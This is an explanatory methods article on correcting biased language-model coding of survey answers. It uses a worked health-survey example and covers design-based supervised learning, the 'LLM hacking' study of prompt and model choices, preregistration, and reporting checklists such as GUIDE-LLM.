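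One common repair is to estimate the model's error rates and work backwards:

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of true mentions that the model finds, and f is the share of other answers to which it wrongly adds the code. With each group's own rates, the formula gives (0.305 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.30 for younger patients and (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30 for older ones. But a team that checks accuracy only for the whole survey would use an f of 12.5% for both groups. The formula would then give 23.2% and 36.8%, widening the false gap from 10.5 points to about 13.5.

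### Correcting the totals with a hand-coded sample

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a method that needs no assumption about where the errors fall. They call it design-based supervised learning. People hand-code a random sample, and the difference between the human and the model codes in that sample corrects the total for everyone. In its simplest form, the corrected code for one answer is:

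Ỹ = Q + (R / π) × (Y − Q)

Q is the model's code for an answer (1 if the model applies the code, 0 if not), and Y is the human coder's code. R is 1 if a person coded the answer and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the answer was picked for hand-coding. If nobody hand-coded an answer, the formula returns the model's code.

Suppose the health service hand-codes 100 randomly chosen answers from each group. The probability π is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1, so each difference counts ten times because each hand-coded answer represents ten answers.

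| Result for a hand-coded answer | Expected number, younger | Expected number, older | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model both apply the code | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Only the model applies it | 3.5 | 14 | −9 |
| Only the person applies it | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Neither applies it | 66.5 | 56 | 0 |

For older patients, correcting the 14 wrong additions subtracts 140 from the model's total of 410, and correcting the three misses adds 30, which leaves 300. For younger patients, the sum is 305 − 35 + 30 = 300, so the expected gap between the groups is zero. The method corrects totals, averages and regressions, but not the coding of any one person, because a corrected code of −9 does not describe the patient who wrote that answer.

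In a real study, luck affects how many errors turn up among the 100 answers, so the corrected gap will rarely be exactly zero. Its standard error, which measures the typical size of that random error, comes from adding this variance for the two groups and taking the square root:

variance = v / N + (1 / n − 1 / N) × w

N is the number of answers in the group and n is the number hand-coded. The variance of the true code, v, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The variance of the difference between human and model codes, w, is about 0.065 for younger patients and 0.158 for older ones. The standard error is about 4.9 points if these patients are treated as a sample of a larger population. If the team ignored the model and used only its 200 hand-coded answers, the standard error would be 6.5 points. To reach 4.9 points without the model, the team would have to hand-code about 173 answers per group instead of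 100, so the model saves some hand-coding even though it is badly biased.

The corrected estimate is still much less precise than the uncorrected one seemed. Its 95% interval extends nearly 10 points in each direction, and the study would detect a real gap of 10 points only about half the time. Hand-coding 400 answers per group would reduce the standard error to about 2.7 points.

### What the sample has to be like

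The method works only if the team knows each answer's chance of selection and that chance is above zero. A team may hand-code more answers from a small group, as long as it gives those answers correspondingly smaller weights. It can't use the transcripts somebody happened to read while writing the codebook. It also can't hand-code only the answers the model was least confident about, because the confident answers would then have no chance of selection, and the model may be confidently wrong about older patients.

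The people coding the sample must also not see the model's codes. If they saw those codes and left half of the errors uncorrected, half of the false gap would remain after the correction.

Egami and colleagues' full method replaces the raw model code in the formula with a prediction of the human code. A program makes this prediction from the model's code and whatever else the team knows about each answer, such as the patient's age. The team trains the program on the hand-coded answers but never uses it to predict an answer it was trained on. In the survey, it would learn that the code is right for 89% of the younger patients who receive it and for only 66% of the older ones. Under ideal conditions, this would reduce the standard error to about 4.5 points. A poor prediction makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it in a large sample. Prediction-powered inference, another method published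 in 2023, uses a similar correction.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one of them, a model flagged misinformation with 78% accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated from its uncorrected codes was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the right value less than 1% of the time. Correcting the codes with 100 hand-coded texts removed the bias and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand-coding alone. On a toxicity task where the model was right only 57% of the time, the typical error was 4.9 points with correction and 5.0 with hand-coding alone. Correction therefore keeps a poor model from biasing the estimate, but the result is hardly more accurate than hand-coding alone.

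Rare codes benefit less from the simple formula. If only 5% of patients mentioned needing a relative and the model wrongly added the code to 5% of the others, the simple formula would give a slightly less precise result than the hand-coded sample alone. The full method can avoid this by giving the model's code less weight, but it would have to estimate that weight from about five true cases per hundred hand-coded patients.

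### How often the conclusion changes

The survey is invented, so it can't show how common such errors are. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure that. The paper uses the term "LLM hacking" for reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, intentionally or not.

They had 18 models label the texts for 37 coding tasks from 21 social science datasets, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the result from human labels with those from the model labels.

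| Result with model labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Shows a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and those where they don't. GPT-4o did best of the 18 models. Random labels would have had an overall risk of 53%, so the smallest Llama model was barely better than guessing. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

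The risk was highest for results close to the usual significance threshold, p = 0.05, but it didn't disappear for stronger results. On several tasks, the models also did worse than a simulated coder that had the same F1 score but made errors at random. That suggests the models' errors were related to the groups under comparison, as in the invented survey.

### Reading the 31%

This study's regression explained only 15% of the variation in errors, and prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of that explained share. Whether a difference had been found at all was by far the strongest predictor, followed by the task. The study measured just two features of a prompt: whether it contained examples and how detailed it was. The result is a good reason not to expect a longer prompt to solve the problem. It doesn't show that wording has no effect on a particular study, though people often take it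 to mean that prompts don't matter.

The same experiment shows how far a researcher could change the conclusions by deliberately switching models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. The 94% figure is less alarming given that each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, since 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Tests on the models' labels aren't independent, but trying so many combinations still makes a false positive more likely. With only the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 70% of hypotheses.

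Some features of the design could make the 31% too high for other work. About half of the hypotheses split the texts by a keyword, for example comparing tweets that mention Trump with tweets that don't. A model may react to the keyword itself, so its errors seem especially likely to differ between the groups. The models also had to answer within 20 tokens, a few words at most, which left no room for the reasoning that made some models much more reliable in the humanitarian coding test. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the 31% could be too low for real interviews, which include difficult passages.

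They also compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Mixing human and model labels without correction produced false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, compared with about 10% when using 100 human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning reduced false positives substantially. Confidence-driven inference, a related method, reduced them to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. It has humans label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong, records each text's chance of selection, and estimates how much weight to give the model's labels.

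The corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than uncorrected mixing did, but much of that gap reflects warranted uncertainty. The comparison counts a difference as real if human labels for the whole dataset show it, and some datasets had 10,000 texts. Researchers can't reliably detect a small difference with a hundred hand-coded texts, and they only appear to do so with uncorrected labels because they are assuming every model code is correct.

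Baumann and colleagues found that 1,000 human labels alone gave a better balance between false positives and missed differences than any method that combined human labels with a model's. Egami and colleagues had found the opposite, and in one test their method beat hand-coding alone by 14%. The results may conflict because Baumann and colleagues included some tasks on which the models scored very badly, and a correction gains little from a bad model. In their smaller datasets, 1,000 labels also covered over half of the texts, so the model's labels could add little. A team can check whether a correction helps with its own data by calculating the estimate with and without the model's labels, using the same hand-coded sample, and comparing the standard errors.

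### Newer models and ambiguous answers

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with the leading models of 2026. The closest study is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on coding tasks from 14 political science studies. Nakamura, Tan and Yean coded the same 100 texts per study, using the same instructions and without discussing difficult cases.

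On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha among human coders was 0.61. Alpha between the models and the human coders was between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except the oldest. On the other seven tasks, the human figure fell to 0.28 and the models' to between 0.29 and 0.44. People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts. Rewriting one vague codebook raised agreement among people from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models improved by a similar amount.

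Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between a model and a person often comes from an ambiguous text or rule, and that the human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct. This is a fair objection to studies that count every departure from human labels as an error. It also suggests rewriting the definition, which is inexpensive, before paying for more hand-coding. But the coders had no training in the tasks, so a practised team would have set a higher standard. The study also compares overall agreement rather than errors by group.

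One proposal for texts that remain ambiguous is to report a range. The lower end counts every ambiguous answer as "no" and the upper end counts every one as "yes". Suppose 250 of the 1,000 answers in each group clearly mention needing a relative and another 100 are ambiguous. Each group's share then lies between 25% and 35%, and the gap between the groups could be anything from −10 to +10 points. Because people can't check thousands of answers for ambiguity, the method estimates it from disagreement among several models, then corrects the estimate with a random sample that people have reviewed.

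The basic version assumes that the codes on unambiguous answers are right, so it wouldn't remove the false gap in the survey if the model had added the code to answers that clearly didn't warrant it, for example by coding "my daughter drove me to the clinic" as needing a relative to connect.

### What correction can't repair

A correction is only as accurate as the human codes it relies on. Suppose the people coding the survey code younger patients perfectly but miss a third of older patients' true mentions, because older patients phrase them indirectly. Their codes would put the shares at 30% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, and the corrected estimate would move towards those figures. The correction would replace a false gap of 10.5 points with a false gap of 10 points in the other direction, and the confidence interval would not reveal the error. Egami and colleagues acknowledge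 that their method is sensitive to such errors. If coders may share such a bias, the team should have independent verifiers check part of the sample before using it for the correction.

Correction formulas also cannot restore a theme that nobody generated, because there are no codes to correct. Which themes are missing can depend on the model. In *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), eight models each built a set of categories from the same 668 interviews, and the sets differed in how finely they divided the material. Each model was highly consistent with itself, but the models agreed with one another much less. Running one model several times could therefore produce stable codes and still miss a category that another model would have included.

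The hand-coded sample can help here if the coders can mark points that the codebook doesn't cover, as Consult's reviewers could. The team then has to add the missing code and run the model again.

This statistical work adds little for the forty interviews. Correction becomes useful when a study has thousands of answers and its finding depends on a count or a comparison.

### Committing to a plan before seeing the result

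A corrected result can still mislead if the team tried ten prompts and reported only the one with the largest gap. Correction removes the average bias from each version but leaves some random error, and choosing the largest gap tends to favor versions in which that error makes the gap look bigger. Running paired prompts shows whether wording matters, as long as the team reports both results.

Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, normally protects against this kind of selection. It works less well with language models, since anyone can privately run the whole analysis in an afternoon, pick a favourable prompt and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests that researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models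 qualify, and then run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released. They can't tune the prompt to that model beforehand because it doesn't exist when they register.

They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which they assumed was none. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which was about half the time. They used 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. When a combination had produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 74% of cases for the reviews and 73% for the diets. In their pre-registered test, six of seven such combinations did not produce a false result on the next model, Grok 4.20.

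These results are encouraging, but the diet test made a false result easy to produce. A setting counted as successful manipulation if it labelled the second day as lower in at least 53% of 100 cases, which coin tosses would achieve about 31% of the time. The 73% is therefore close to what would be expected if the next model answered at random. Using the next model is still better than letting researchers keep a result they have searched for, but it doesn't protect against a bias that successive models share, so if every model over-codes older patients, the next one will too.

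Such a registration has to be specific. Thomas and colleagues provide a template that covers the exact prompts and settings, the formula for the outcome, the number of items, what counts as an invalid answer and how many invalid answers would exclude a model. A team that can't wait for a new model could develop its prompt on a random half of the answers, register the prompt and run it once on the other half. This weaker safeguard depends on the team not having looked at the second half, but it stops them from fitting the prompt to chance patterns in the answers they report.

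### What to disclose

Readers can't judge any of this from the usual methods section. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies published up to May 2025. Of these, 75% gave no model settings, 45% didn't state how the researchers had accessed the model, and 13% gave no details of the prompting. Forty-nine of the 75 had refined their prompts over several rounds, so rejected prompts must be common. Nearly all (97%) had people check the output, but such checks can range from blind coding to a quick look at the model's themes.

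The most widely agreed standard so far is GUIDE-LLM, presented in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues developed it through two rounds of expert voting, with 80 experts in the second. Its 14 items include the exact model version and date of access, the settings, the full prompts, how people validated the output, whether the code is available and any ties to AI companies. An extension of COREQ, a long-established checklist for interview studies, is also in development.

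GUIDE-LLM is a good minimum, but it would not have exposed the false gap in the survey. Feuerriegel and colleagues list an assessment of bias and a comparison with other models as optional items, because neither got the two-thirds vote needed for the main list. None of the 14 items specifically covers versions that the researchers tried and dropped. A study that compares groups of people should do both optional checks and report the dropped versions.

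| What to disclose | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date and means of access | Which model produced the codes, since a name like "ChatGPT" covers many |
| Full prompts, settings and any system-wide instructions | Whether the wording pushed the coding in one direction |
| Every model and prompt tried, with the result of each and the rule for choosing | Whether the finding appears in only one version |
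| How the team picked the hand-coded sample, and whether the coders saw the model's codes | Whether a correction is valid, and how much anchoring to expect |
| Missed and wrongly added codes for each group | Whether errors could have created or hidden a difference |
| The main result before and after correction | How much the finding depends on the model's errors |

Recording the model's version doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the analysis. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that companies may change their models without notice and that older ones can be hard to recover. Teams should therefore keep the model's raw output and share as much of it as the participants' privacy allows.

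The health service could disclose the most important information in a few sentences. It could report that the model applied the code *needs relative to connect* to 30.5% of younger patients and 41% of older patients, and that two people who hadn't seen the model's codes then checked 100 random answers from each group. They found three missed codes in each group, along with four wrong additions among the younger patients and 14 among the older patients. The corrected shares were 29.5% and 30%, a difference of 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to 10.
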